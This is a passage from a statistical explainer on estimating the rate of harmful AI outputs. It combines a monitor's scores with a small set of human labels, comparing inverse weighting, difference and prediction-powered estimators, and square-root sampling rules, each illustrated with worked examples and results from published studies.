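Wang and colleagues compared the weighted and unweighted fits on simulated data that met the main condition, a correct model. They ran each simulation 500 times with 100,000 data points. For logistic regression with 20 coefficients, the unweighted fit had the smaller error under all four feature distributions. In one of them, the weighted fit's error was a little over 1.15 times as large. The difference was bigger in Poisson regression with 100 coefficients, where the weighted fit's error was about 1.5 times as large in one setting and twice as large in the other. In linear regression, the unweighted fit again had the smaller error in every case, and the difference was largest when the features had many extreme values.

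They also used two real datasets, of 21,263 superconductors and 5 million simulated particle collisions. The true coefficients are unknown for these, so they measured how far each fit was from the ordinary fit on the full data. The unweighted fit was closer on both. This is some evidence that the result holds even when the model is only roughly right, because in that case the weighted fit converges to the full-data fit and the unweighted one generally doesn't. At the sample sizes they used, the extra scatter from the weights was presumably larger than the gap between the two limits. More labels reduce the scatter but not the gap, so the weighted fit could be closer in a larger sample.

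### When the selection depends on the label

The argument for dropping the weights fails if harmful outputs are more likely to enter the sample than harmless ones with the same features. An auditor can't select on labels nobody has collected, but a company that reuses an old labelled dataset can. So can a researcher who has all the labels and takes a subsample to save computing time. *More Efficient Estimation for Logistic Regression with Optimal Subsample* (Wang, 2018) covers the researcher's case.

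The sampling probabilities there are proportional to the surprise, |y − p|, times a factor that depends on the features, where p again comes from a pilot. If one of 100 outputs in the middle band is harmful, it has a surprise of 0.99, and the 99 harmless ones have 0.01 each, which also adds up to 0.99. The sample therefore contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs on average. The same happens in every band, so all the coefficients in an unweighted fit are close to zero, as if no feature made any difference.

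Wang adapts a correction from earlier work by Fithian and Hastie, adding the pilot's coefficients to those of the unweighted fit. This works because the log-odds in the sample equal the true log-odds minus the pilot's log-odds. If the pilot wrongly puts the middle band at 2%, the harmful output has a surprise of 0.98 and the harmless ones have 1.98 in total. The odds in the sample are then about 0.495, which is the true odds (1/99) divided by the pilot's (2/98). Adding the pilot's log-odds back recovers the true log-odds even though the pilot was wrong. The correction also depends on the logistic model being correct. If the model is wrong, Wang's theory requires a good pilot, and a small one can inflate the variance.

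Wang proved that the corrected fit is at least as precise as the weighted fit in large samples. The two are equally precise if the sampling depends on surprise alone. In simulations with 10,000 data points, a pilot of 200 and main samples of 100 to 1,000, the weighted fit's mean squared error was up to 2.5 times the corrected fit's. The weighted fit was sometimes slightly better in one of the six settings, where features often took extreme values and the sampling probabilities came from a simplified formula. With the same formula, it was also sometimes better on the particle data when the main sample was small. When the sampling was with replacement, the usual formula underestimated the corrected fit's variance in the one setting where only about 5% of the data points had the rarer label, and harmful outputs in an audit are much rarer than that.

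Zhu and Jiang (2018), in *Subsampled Optimization*, found much less favourable results for equal weighting. They generated 100,000 data points and measured how far the weighted and equally weighted fits were from the fit to all the points. The table gives the mean squared error of the equally weighted fit divided by that of the weighted fit, so a figure above 1 means the weighted fit had the lower error.

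| Model | Selection depends on | Model correct | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Features only | 0.45–0.49 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Linear regression | Features and label | 2.6–9.4 | 9.2–29 |
| Logistic regression | Features and label | 85–442 | 49–584 |

The enormous ratios come from fits that don't correct for label-dependent selection. They show that an auditor can't simply drop the weights when selection depends on the labels, but they aren't evidence against Wang's corrected version, which Zhu and Jiang didn't test.

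The features-only row is more relevant to an audit. Dropping the weights halved the error under a correct model and raised it by half or more under a wrong one. The wrong model was only mildly wrong, because its straight line was still correct and Zhu and Jiang only made the noise grow with the size of one feature. Data points with extreme features were the most likely to be sampled and also the noisiest, so the weights probably helped by reducing their influence. The claim that frequently sampled points are the most informative depends on the model's assumption about noise as well as on its line.

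### Using a surrogate to find rare cases

A surrogate label, such as the monitor's verdict, is easier to get than the human label but is error-prone. Medical researchers have the same problem as the auditor. They want to know which patients have a condition, but an expert needs time to read each patient's notes. The billing codes in the record are a rough guide to who has the condition, and researchers have used surrogates like these to choose which records to read.

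*Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes* (Tan and Heagerty, 2019) splits the records by a yes-or-no surrogate and samples an equal number from each group. Suppose 10% of patients have the condition, and the surrogate flags 40% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. About 47% of flagged patients and 6.6% of the others then have the condition, so labelling 250 from each group would find about 134 cases. A random sample would need about 1,340 labels to find as many. As in Pinterest's arithmetic, the surrogate's false alarms matter more than its missed cases when the condition is rare.

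Tan and Heagerty wanted a classifier that ranks patients well, which they measured by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In a simulation with 100,000 records and a condition present in 5% of them, reaching an AUC of 0.85 took 3,000 randomly chosen labels, 1,500 labels split equally between flagged and unflagged patients, or 1,000 labels with three flagged patients for every unflagged one. With a surrogate that raised more false alarms, the equal split needed 2,500 labels. When the classifier was fitted with a different method, that surrogate saved almost no labels.

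They then tested the design on X-ray and other imaging reports from a study of 178,333 patients, using billing codes as the surrogate for spinal fractures. The codes had very few false alarms but caught only about 27% of the fractures. With 250 labels, the average AUC was 0.86 for the equal split and 0.74 for random sampling.

The classifier was trained without inverse weights, so the surrogate had to be one of its features. Otherwise the selection would have depended on something outside the model, and the argument for leaving out the weights would no longer hold. Tan and Heagerty did use inverse weights when testing the classifier, because its AUC in the whole population is an average over patients. In their simulations, a test sample with an equal split gave about the same precision as a random one, but a three-to-one split was noticeably less precise, probably because some weights were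 extreme. They also warn that a classifier trained on so many extra cases may be poorly calibrated, and suggest recalibrating it afterwards. Recalibration would be important for a company that wanted to average its classifier's predictions into a harm rate.

In the example log, taking 500 labels from the high band and 500 from the rest would find about 150 harmful outputs instead of 4, but on average fewer than one of them would come from outside the high band. A classifier trained on these outputs would mostly learn to recognize the kinds of harm the monitor already catches. Tan and Heagerty raise a similar concern about fractures. They note that requiring two billing codes instead of one would reduce false alarms, but could fill the sample with long-standing fractures and miss recent ones.

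### Labelling in waves

*Optimal Multi-Wave Validation of Secondary Use Data with Outcome and Exposure Misclassification* (Lotspeich, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) covers a case in which both the outcome and its suspected cause come from unreliable records. Its example is a network of HIV clinics with data on about 50,000 patients, and the question is whether patients treated for tuberculosis are more likely to complete treatment if a laboratory test confirmed the diagnosis. Checking every record is expensive. One clinic in Nashville spends over $60,000 a year to validate the records of about 4,000 patients. An auditor would face a similar problem when testing whether harm is more common in conversations about medicine, if one classifier had judged the harm and another had assigned the topics.

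Lotspeich and colleagues sort patients into strata by the recorded outcome, the recorded cause and other known facts such as the clinic. They then choose how many records to check in each stratum so that they can estimate one coefficient, the log odds ratio between cause and outcome, as precisely as possible. No formula gives the best allocation, so a computer searches for it, first in coarse steps and then in steps of a single patient. Every stratum gets a minimum number of checks, because without any it would be impossible to estimate how often its records are wrong.

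Lotspeich and colleagues use no inverse weights in their fit, but they include the unchecked records. For each unchecked record, they add up the probability of the recorded values under all four combinations of true outcome and true cause. This requires a model of how the errors arise as well as a model of the outcome. They chose this method because it makes the fullest use of the data when all the models are correct, and they acknowledge that weighted estimators tend to be more robust because they rely on fewer assumptions.

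The best allocation depends on the error rates and coefficients that the study is meant to estimate. Lotspeich and colleagues therefore check records in two or more waves, using each wave to plan the next. In simulations, this came close enough to the ideal allocation to give notably more precise estimates than the usual design, which checks equal numbers of records in each stratum. An auditor could also label outputs in waves, and would then learn early if the monitor was missing harms in the low band.

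### Labelling what the surrogate missed

Park and Lee (2026), in *Surrogate-assisted optimal sampling for risk prediction under measurement constraints*, allocate labels in nearly the opposite way to Tan and Heagerty. They assume that a positive surrogate is always right, so that, for example, every patient with a recorded diagnosis of depression is depressed. Labelling those patients would add no information, so they label only patients without a diagnosis, some of whom are also depressed.

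For logistic regression, their sampling probabilities are again proportional to √(p(1 − p)) times a measure of how unusual the features are. But they keep the inverse weights and set a minimum sampling probability for every record. They aim to minimize cross-entropy on new data, which is the sum of −log of the probability the model assigned to each actual outcome. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily and rewards calibration as well as good ranking.

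They tested the method on two datasets. The first had 767 hospital admissions, about 31% of which involved depression. The second had 3,425 patient records for predicting strokes, about 5% of which were positive, and it had no surrogates. With 200 labels, the cross-entropy on the depression data was 383 for their design and 414 for random sampling, compared with 362 for a model fitted to every label. On the stroke data, it was 731 for their design and 964 for random sampling. In a simulation where a fifth of the positive surrogates were false, their method did almost as well as when all were true. In the example log, 70% of the outputs in the high band are harmless, so treating that band as confirmed harm would violate the assumption that positive surrogates are true far more severely than the simulation did.

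The comparison with random sampling also leaves out the pilot labels that Park and Lee's design used, 100 on the depression data and 300 on the stroke data. Once these are counted, the design's advantage disappears. On the depression data, 300 labels in total gave a cross-entropy of about 383 with either method. On the stroke data, random sampling gave 614 with 400 labels, while the optimal design gave a worse 731 with 500 in total. Park and Lee point out that the pilot labels could also go into the final fit, which should narrow the gap, but they didn't test this. An auditor whose monitor already supplies usable scores might not need a pilot, and would then have more to gain from such a design.

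## Predicting every label and correcting with the audit

A Horvitz-Thompson audit uses the monitor's scores only to choose which outputs to label. An unweighted regression also uses them to calculate the estimate, which can be badly off if the regression model is wrong. A third approach combines the two. The auditor predicts the label of every output in the log, averages the predictions, and uses a weighted random audit to estimate and correct their average error. The corrected estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, and good predictions make it more precise.

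### The difference estimator

Let f be the predicted label of an output, which is usually the monitor's score. As before, y is the human label and π the inclusion probability. The difference estimator of the harm rate is

estimate = (1/N) × Σ f + (1/N) × Σ (y − f)/π,

with the first sum over all N outputs and the second over the labelled ones. The first part is the harm rate that the scores imply on their own. The second part is a Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the average prediction error.

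The proof that it is unbiased uses the same indicator I as before, which averages π over repeated draws. The second part therefore averages (1/N) × Σ (y − f) over the whole log, and the estimate averages

(1/N) × Σ f + (1/N) × Σ (y − f) = (1/N) × Σ y,

which is the harm rate. The predictions cancel whatever they are. However, the auditor has to fix them without using the audit's own labels, and every output whose prediction could be wrong needs some chance of selection. For Horvitz-Thompson, only harmful outputs needed that chance. A harmless output with a score of 5% also has an error to correct.

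The average prediction is the same in every draw, so it adds nothing to the variance. With independent draws, the variance is

variance = (1/N²) × Σ (y − f)² × (1 − π)/π, summed over all N outputs.

The only change from the Horvitz-Thompson variance is that (y − f)² replaces y. A harmful output with a prediction of 0.9 counts as 0.01 instead of 1, but a harmless output with the same prediction counts as 0.81 instead of 0.

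In the three-output log, A and C are harmful and the inclusion probabilities are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. Suppose the predictions are 0.8 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.6 for C. The estimates from the eight possible samples then range from 0.43 to 1.17, compared with 0 to 2 for Horvitz-Thompson, and the standard error falls from 0.67 to 0.24. If the predictions are backwards (0, 1 and 0), the estimates still average 2/3, but the standard error rises to 0.75.

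Predictions also help with Basu's elephants. Suppose each of the 50 elephants weighed 5 tonnes three years ago and has gained 50 kilograms since, so the herd now weighs 252.5 tonnes. With the old weights as predictions, the owner would estimate 250.05 tonnes after weighing Sambo and 495 tonnes after weighing any other elephant. The second estimate is nearly double the true weight, but Horvitz-Thompson would give about 24,700 tonnes in that case.

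### From survey sampling to prediction-powered inference

Survey statisticians have used this estimator since the 1970s. The usual reference is Cassel, Särndal and Wretman (1976), *Some results on generalized difference estimation and generalized regression estimation*. The regression version multiplies the predictions by a slope fitted to the sample. Statisticians call this approach model-assisted. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) explains that the approach uses a model to gain precision without assuming that the model is correct.

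In 1994 James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao derived the same form while studying missing data, where it is called augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW). For an auditor, the missing data are the labels nobody collected. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes AIPW as safe because a poor predictor can make the estimate less precise but can't bias it. In medical records, researchers often have to estimate how likely each value was to go missing, and AIPW then works only if either that estimate or the predictions are right. An auditor sets the inclusion probabilities, so the predictions don't have to be right.

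Machine-learning researchers know the method as prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combined a small set of trusted labels with a large set of model predictions, and acknowledged that their estimator of an average is the difference estimator. They extended the idea to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients. For an average, their 95% interval extends either side of the estimate by

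1.96 × √(variance of (y − f)/n + variance of f/N),

where n is the number of labels. The second term appears because they treat the log as a sample from a wider population. In the example population it is about 0.03% of the first.

Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, sets out the equivalence line by line and warns about comparisons between groups. Suppose a company compares the harm rates of two model versions, and the monitor scores version A 0.1 percentage points too high on average and version B 0.1 points too low. If the auditor estimates a single average error from all the labels and applies it to both versions, the correction cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other, and the comparison stays wrong by 0.2 points however many labels the auditor buys. Estimating a separate correction for each version avoids this, but each estimate then uses fewer labels.

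The guarantee also weakens if the auditor trains the predictor on the audit labels. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) notes that statisticians rarely have a good predictor that doesn't depend on the sample, so they fit one to the sample and accept an estimator that is unbiased only in large samples. An auditor can instead split the labels into parts and use each part to correct a predictor trained on the others. This problem doesn't arise if the predictor is a monitor trained on earlier data.

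### What a weak monitor's predictions are worth

Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 outputs uniformly from the example population and uses the calibrated scores as predictions. Among outputs with score p, the average of y is p and the average of (y − f)² is p(1 − p). The prediction therefore removes a share p of each band's contribution to the variance, which is 30% in the high band, 1% in the middle band and 0.02% in the low band.

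| Band | Sum of y (no predictions) | Sum of (y − f)² (with predictions) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3,000 | 2,100 |
| Middle | 900 | 891 |
| Low | 180 | 180 |
| All | 4,080 | 3,171 |

The total falls by 22%, and the standard error falls from 0.202 to 0.178 percentage points. The gain is small because even in the high band the monitor cannot reliably distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones. If the high band held the same 3,000 harmful outputs but only 333 harmless ones, the standard error would be about 0.117. Neyman's allocation gives a lower standard error, 0.083, with the original weak monitor and no predictions in the estimate.

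The predictions have to be probabilities rather than just 0 or 1. Suppose the auditor sets f to 1 for every output in the high band and 0 for the rest. The 7,000 harmless outputs in the high band have an error of −1 each, and the 1,080 harmful outputs elsewhere have an error of 1. The sum of squared errors is 8,080, twice the sum without predictions, and the standard error rises to 0.284 points.

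A later version of prediction-powered inference solves this problem with tuning, which multiplies every prediction by a number λ chosen to minimize the variance. Mozer shows that this version matches the regression estimator of the 1970s. For the verdicts above, the best λ is about 0.30. This turns each verdict of 1 into a prediction of 30%, the true share of harm in the high band, and recovers nearly all of the 22% reduction.

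Chen, Guo and Li (2026) derive a planning rule from this in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. With tuned predictions and a large log, the number of labels needed falls by a fraction R², the squared correlation between predictions and labels. In the example R² is 0.22, so 780 labels with predictions would give as accurate an estimate as 1,000 without them. Their formulas for yes-or-no classifiers imply that, when harm is rare, R² is close to the classifier's recall multiplied by its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The table applies these formulas to the excellent classifier from Pinterest's arithmetic, which flags 90% of harmful items and 0.1% of harmless ones.

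| Harm rate | Flags that are correct | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 88% |
| 1% | 90% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 43% |
| 0.01% | 8% | 7% |

The same classifier saves most of the labels for a common harm and almost none for a very rare one. A better formula can't improve on this by much. Chen and colleagues point out that when labels are drawn at random and verdicts are yes-or-no, 1 − R² is the best that any approximately unbiased estimator can achieve in large samples. The same limit applies to scores once they are calibrated. To do better, the auditor needs a better predictor or a different way of choosing which outputs to label.

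Tuning λ also adds some error of its own. *No Free Lunch* (2025) studied tuning when the researcher estimates λ from the same small set of labels. With normally distributed labels, tuning helps only if the correlation and the sample are both large enough, and it always hurts if the correlation is zero. A uniform audit of the example log would provide about ten high-band outputs for estimating λ. An auditor with roughly calibrated scores may do better to fix λ at 1.

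The difference estimator can also give a negative harm rate. If the 1,000 labelled outputs included 12 from the high band and 90 from the middle, and none was harmful, the estimate would be about −0.06%.

### Labelling where the predictions are likely to be wrong

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, keep the difference estimator but choose the inclusion probabilities to suit it. By the same reasoning as for Neyman's allocation, the best π is proportional to the size of the prediction error. Nobody knows the error before labelling, so the rule uses its typical size given the output's features x:

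π ∝ √(expected value of (y − f)² given x).

If the score p is calibrated and serves as the prediction, the expected squared error is p(1 − p). The rule is then Neyman's allocation, with each score treated as its own band. In the example, the standard error is 0.083 points, the same as for Neyman's allocation without predictions. If the auditor fixes the number of labels in each band, the estimates with and without predictions are identical, because all outputs in a band share a score and the predictions cancel. With independent draws, the predictions reduce the standard error only from 0.086 to 0.083 points.

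Zrnic and Candès estimate the size of errors in two ways. For numerical outcomes, they train a second model on past data to predict |y − f|. For yes-or-no outcomes, they predict the more likely label and sample in proportion to the smaller of p and 1 − p. The second method has two drawbacks for an auditor in the example. Every band has a score below 50%, so every prediction would be "harmless" and the difference estimator would reduce to Horvitz-Thompson. The sampling probabilities would also be proportional to the score rather than to its square root, which makes a large difference when scores range from 0.02% to 30%.

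Zrnic and Candès also mix their rule with uniform sampling, which puts a floor under each item's inclusion probability in case the model is confident and wrong. A sequential version goes through the data one item at a time and retrains the model as labels arrive. An item's prediction and inclusion probability may depend on earlier labels but not on its own, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

They tested the method on three datasets and counted how many labels each approach needed for a 90% interval of the same width. "Classical" means a uniform sample without predictions.

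| Quantity estimated | Labels saved against classical | Labels saved against uniform sampling with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 US election | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Link between age and income in California | about 80% | over 60% |
| Link between two properties of proteins | over 75% | 20–25% |

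The intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The headline saving of over 80% of labels is relative to an auditor who uses no model. For Biden's approval, predictions with uniform sampling would already have saved about 80%, and choosing which labels to collect cut the remaining 20% by a quarter. Political approval is a common outcome, and people's background predicts it well.

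The total saving in the example log is nearly the same, 83%, but here most of it comes from moving the labels. Predictions save only 22% of the labels, and moving the labels saves 78% of those that remain. These figures assume calibrated scores, and an auditor whose monitor is wrong about the low band would save less.

Zrnic and Candès also tried a model trained on only 10 survey responses. Their results imply that, without retraining, choosing labels by the model's uncertainty took roughly a sixth more labels than choosing them uniformly. With retraining after every 100 new responses, it took 30–35% fewer. In a harm audit, 100 uniformly drawn outputs would usually include no harmful ones, so retraining would take much longer to help.

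### When scoring costs money too

A small classifier can score every output for almost nothing, but a large language model judge may not be as cheap. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) consider a stream of items that a cheap "weak rater" scores and a more expensive "strong rater" may also label. They ask how many items to score and how many of those to label.

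Suppose the evaluator labels the same share s of all scored items. Let V be the variance of the labels and E the average squared error of the scores. The variance of the estimate is (V − E + E/s) divided by the number of items scored. Each scored item costs the price of a score plus s times the price of a label. Minimizing the variance for a fixed budget gives

s = √( (price of a score / price of a label) × E/(V − E) ).

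If the formula gives more than 1, the best policy is to label everything and not use the weak rater. This happens when E is at least V × label price/(label price + score price). But the formula assumes that the auditor pays for a score on every item. If the auditor can label outputs without scoring them, the maximum price worth paying for scores is lower. It is the price at which the best mix of scores and labels is no more precise than spending the whole budget on labels. In the example log, calibrated scores are worth buying for a uniform audit only if a score costs less than about 6% of a label. The raw verdicts aren't worth using even if free, because their squared error is about twice the variance of the labels.

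The better policy sets each item's probability of being labelled in proportion to the square root of its expected squared error, as in active statistical inference, but labels every item whose error is likely to be above a threshold. This clipping is necessary because a probability can't exceed 1, and the earlier rule was derived without that limit. No formula gives the threshold, so a computer tries a range of values.

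Suppose a score costs a thousandth of a label and the budget is the price of 1,000 labels. Scoring the whole example log would use up the budget. With a constant share, the auditor should score about 16,500 randomly chosen outputs and label 6% of them, which gives a standard error of 0.181 points. With the item-dependent policy, the auditor should score about 34,700 and label roughly 49% of those in the high band, 11% in the middle and 1.5% in the low. The standard error is then 0.086 points, almost as low as if scores for all million outputs were free. If a score costs a hundredth of a label, clipping applies and the auditor labels every high-band output they score.

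These calculations use error sizes that a real auditor has to estimate. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested two ways to estimate them. In the first, they measured how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 across 1,073 comparisons, using policy settings taken from comparisons of other models. A small language model was the weak rater, and the majority verdict of ten runs of a larger one stood in for the human. Reaching a root mean squared error of 5 percentage points took about 40% of the budget that the strong rater alone would have needed. It took about 50% on a subset containing only the cases where the weak rater was most or least certain.

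The second way was to label the first 200 items in full and estimate the settings from those. The improvement over the strong rater alone was smaller but consistent, including on a question-answering dataset with human labels. On that dataset and the full set of model comparisons, choosing items by estimated error did little better than labelling a constant share. A policy based on the true errors would often have done much better, so the weak point was the model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

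This cold start would be much harder in a harm audit. With a harm rate of 0.408%, about 44% of starts of 200 labels would contain no harmful output. In those cases, the auditor would estimate both V and the monitor's missed harms as zero. Settings from last month's audit or a similar product would be safer, provided the auditor adds a floor.

### Choosing each label in light of the last

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to estimating a model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are, over a fixed pool of items. In an audit, the human harm label takes the place of the loss, and the monitor's score takes the place of the predicted loss.

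Their method picks items one at a time without replacement, and each pick can depend on all earlier labels. It then averages, over the labelled items,

weight × (loss − λ × (predicted loss − average predicted loss over the pool)).

The weight accounts for the probability of that pick and the number of items left, and it equals 1 if every pick is uniform. With λ fixed, the estimate is unbiased however the picks are made. A second model predicts the typical size of the bracket for each item, and the probability of picking an item is proportional to that prediction, with a small uniform part mixed in. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tried λ = 1, λ = 0.5 and a value re-estimated after every 100 labels. Re-estimating λ adds a small bias that fades as labels accumulate.

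They ran 1,000 trials with 500 labels on each of six datasets, four of numerical tables and two of images. Their method generally had a lower median squared error than random sampling, weighted sampling without predictions, and a method that fills in every missing loss from a model. But filling in losses was sometimes more accurate with very few labels, and on one image dataset λ = 1 only matched random sampling. Separate tests showed that much of the gain came from matching the sampling rule to the predictions, since using the same predictions with an ordinary sampling rule did worse. The 90% intervals reached their target coverage with no more labels than the alternatives needed.

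On both image collections, random sampling beat weighted sampling without predictions, probably because the model guiding the picks tracked the losses poorly. Predictions reduced the resulting error by shrinking the quantities that the weights multiply. An auditor can't rely on this for rare harms, because a harmful output with a score near zero has a prediction error of almost 1. The main comparison also uses the median squared error, which hides the occasional very large estimation error that such an output would cause.

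### Correcting only part of the bias

In the earlier example, the monitor that scored the middle band at 2% instead of 1% had a bias of 0.09 percentage points. A uniform audit of 1,000 labels would remove that bias but add a standard error of about 0.18 points.

Many parallel audits can give some indication of whether the bias is small enough to leave uncorrected, which a single audit can't. Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing*, consider an analyst with many similar estimates, such as harm rates for 50 countries, each with its own noisy estimate of the monitor's bias. Their method pools the bias estimates to estimate how large the biases usually are. If the biases average zero with variance A, and a bias estimate has variance τ², the method subtracts only a fraction A/(A + τ²) of that estimate.

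If the biases are typically 0.09 points and each bias estimate has a standard error of 0.18, the analyst subtracts a fifth of each estimated bias. The typical error of the final estimates is then about 0.08 points instead of 0.18. Ling and colleagues report substantially shorter intervals in comparisons of language models.

The method gives up the guarantee that each estimate is unbiased. Its intervals are accurate only on average across the tasks, and only if the biases behave like random draws from one distribution. Suppose the monitor misses a new kind of harm in one country and works well in the other 49. The method would probably treat much of that country's large correction as noise and remove it, leaving the estimate of its harm rate too low.

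## Which outputs to label: by risk, by its square root, or riskiest first

The Horvitz-Thompson and difference estimators are both unbiased for any inclusion probabilities above zero, so the choice of probabilities affects only their precision. One option is to make an output's inclusion probability proportional to its score, so that an output ten times as likely to be harmful is ten times as likely to be labelled. In the example population, labelling 1,000 outputs chosen this way would find about 223 harmful ones, compared with 4 in a uniform sample, but would estimate the harm rate no more precisely.

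### Sampling by risk gives the same variance as sampling uniformly

Call the harm rate θ and an output's score p. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to Nθ over the log. Suppose the auditor makes n draws with replacement, and each draw picks a given output with probability q = p/(Nθ). A single draw gives the estimate

y/(Nq) = θy/p,

which is θ/p if the output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The output is harmful with probability p, so the estimate averages θ. The average of its square is

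Σ q × p × (θ/p)² = Σ θ/N = θ,

with both sums over all N outputs. The variance of one draw is this minus the square of the average, or θ − θ², and the variance of the mean of n draws is

θ(1 − θ)/n.

This equals the variance of a uniform sample. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is 0.202 percentage points under either rule. The result also holds if the auditor fixes the number of labels in each band in proportion to the band's expected harm, which gives 735 labels to the high band, 221 to the middle and 44 to the low.

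The extra harmful outputs don't help because nearly all of them come from the high band, which wasn't the main source of uncertainty. A harmful output from the low band now has a weight of about 20,000, so finding one adds 2 percentage points to the estimate, which is five times the true rate. This happens in about one audit in 110 and accounts for 90% of the variance. In the other audits, the estimate leaves out the low band's 180 harmful outputs.

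Audits by risk therefore usually come closer to the truth than uniform audits. Half of them miss by less than about 0.05 points, compared with 0.11 for a uniform sample. Occasional huge errors cancel this advantage in the standard error, but a researcher who judged the two rules by median error would conclude that sampling by risk was much better.

The weights are still necessary, because without them the estimate would be about 22%. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also found that a plain average of actively chosen items was biased.

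### The square-root rule

With independent draws, the variance of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator is (1/N²) × Σ y(1 − π)/π. If the scores are calibrated, y averages p, and the only part that depends on the design is

Σ p/π, summed over all N outputs.

The inclusion probabilities have to add up to the budget n. Raising one of them slightly reduces the sum by p/π² per unit of probability. If this figure is higher for one output than for another, shifting probability towards the first lowers the variance. At the optimum it is the same for every output, so π² is proportional to p and

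π = n√p / Σ√p.

This is the square-root rule. In the example, a high-band output has a score 1,500 times that of a low-band output, and the rule makes it about 39 times as likely to be labelled. The expected numbers of labels are 201 in the high band, 331 in the middle band and 468 in the low band.

The smallest possible value of Σ p/π is (Σ√p)²/n. Dividing this by the value for a uniform sample gives

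(average of √p)² / (average of p).

In the example the ratio is 0.18, so the square-root rule needs 82% fewer labels than a uniform sample for the same precision. This saving comes entirely from the spread of the scores. If every output had the same score, the ratio would be 1 and both methods would need the same number of labels.

Neyman's allocation uses √(p(1 − p)) instead of √p, which is nearly the same for rare harms. With independent draws, both rules give a standard error of 0.086 points in the example.

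The auditor could also make π proportional to some other power of the score, p^γ. The variance is then roughly proportional to

Σ p^γ × Σ p^(1−γ).

Swapping γ and 1 − γ leaves this product unchanged, so uniform sampling (γ = 0) and sampling by risk (γ = 1) are equally precise, and the best exponent is halfway between them, at 0.5. The auditor doesn't need to use exactly 0.5, because exponents of 0.25 and 0.75 both give a standard error of 0.110 points in the example. An exponent above 1 can greatly reduce precision. With γ = 2, the standard error is 6.4 points, about sixteen times the harm rate. In Pinterest's simulation, γ = 1 did clearly better than γ = 0, but the simulated scores weren't calibrated probabilities, so the symmetry between γ and 1 − γ doesn't apply to them.

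### Press's travellers

Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, found the same arithmetic when studying how security staff should choose people for extra screening. Exactly one of N people is a malfeasor, and the authorities know each person's probability p of being that one. Each screening picks a person with probability q, regardless of who has been screened before. If the malfeasor has a selection probability of q, finding them takes 1/q screenings on average. Averaging over who the malfeasor might be gives

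Σ p/q,

which is the same sum as in the audit. Uniform screening takes N screenings on average, and so does screening in proportion to p. Press explains that proportional screening wastes its effort on the same innocent people, who come up again and again because their probabilities are high. The square-root rule minimizes the sum. As Scientific American's *Face Value* put it, someone deemed nine times as likely as the average traveller to be a terrorist should face three times as many screenings.

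Press wanted to find one person quickly, and the square-root rule helps by avoiding repeated screenings of the same people. An auditor wants an accurate rate and doesn't label the same output twice, but large weights make the estimate less precise. Although both problems lead to the same formula, the square-root rule isn't necessarily the best way to catch harmful outputs in a log.

Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, set out sixteen versions of Press's problem, which differ in whether the searcher can list the items, remember past checks and always recognize the target. They derive the square-root rule for a searcher who can't put the items in order and may check the same one again. If the searcher can list and order the items, as an auditor can with a log of scored outputs, and always recognizes the target, the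 best plan is to check each item once, from the highest probability to the lowest.

*Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* (Meng, 2012) argues that even airports should minimize the chance that a terrorist gets through the first time, rather than the average time to detection, because a terrorist who boards with a bomb won't come back to be screened again. In Meng's example, staff can check 220 of 880 travellers. Forty travellers each have a 1 in 100 chance of being the terrorist, 200 have a 1 in 400 chance, and 640 have a 1 in 6,400 chance. The terrorist escapes with probability 75% under uniform screening, 33.75% under the square-root rule and 15% if staff check the 220 riskiest travellers.

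The answer changes again when there are many chances to catch the same person. Meng shows that as the number of rounds grows, the plan that minimizes the chance that the person escapes every round approaches uniform screening. This could matter to a company looking for users who misuse its chatbot every day.

Meng also corrected an error in a later version of Press's argument, where the formula could give probabilities above one. The corrected method checks the riskiest people with certainty and applies the square-root rule to the rest. An auditor with a large budget would need the same correction. In the example, that means a budget above about 50,000 labels, where the formula would assign the high band more labels than it has outputs.

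### Why sampling by risk looks optimal

In active testing, which means choosing the most useful test items to label when evaluating a model, many researchers sample items in proportion to their expected loss. The idea comes from the case where the actual losses are known. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) proves that sampling in proportion to them makes the weighted estimate exactly right after any number of labels. In an audit, the loss is the harm label y. Every draw would pick one of the Nθ harmful outputs, each with probability q = 1/(Nθ), so y/(Nq) would always equal θ.

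An auditor who could do this would already know which outputs were harmful. Replacing the unknown label, y, with its expected value, p, gives sampling by risk, which loses the entire advantage. The correct replacement is the square root of the expected squared label, which is √p because y is 0 or 1 and so y² equals y. The two replacements are close when the loss is predictable, but they differ greatly when it is usually near zero and occasionally large, as with rare harms.

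*Active Testing* (2021) samples by the expected loss that a separate surrogate model predicts. In experiments, this did better than a 2010 rule from Sawade and colleagues, which relied on the model under test to predict its own errors. That supports using a monitor independent of the audited system, but it doesn't show that expected loss is the best quantity to sample by.

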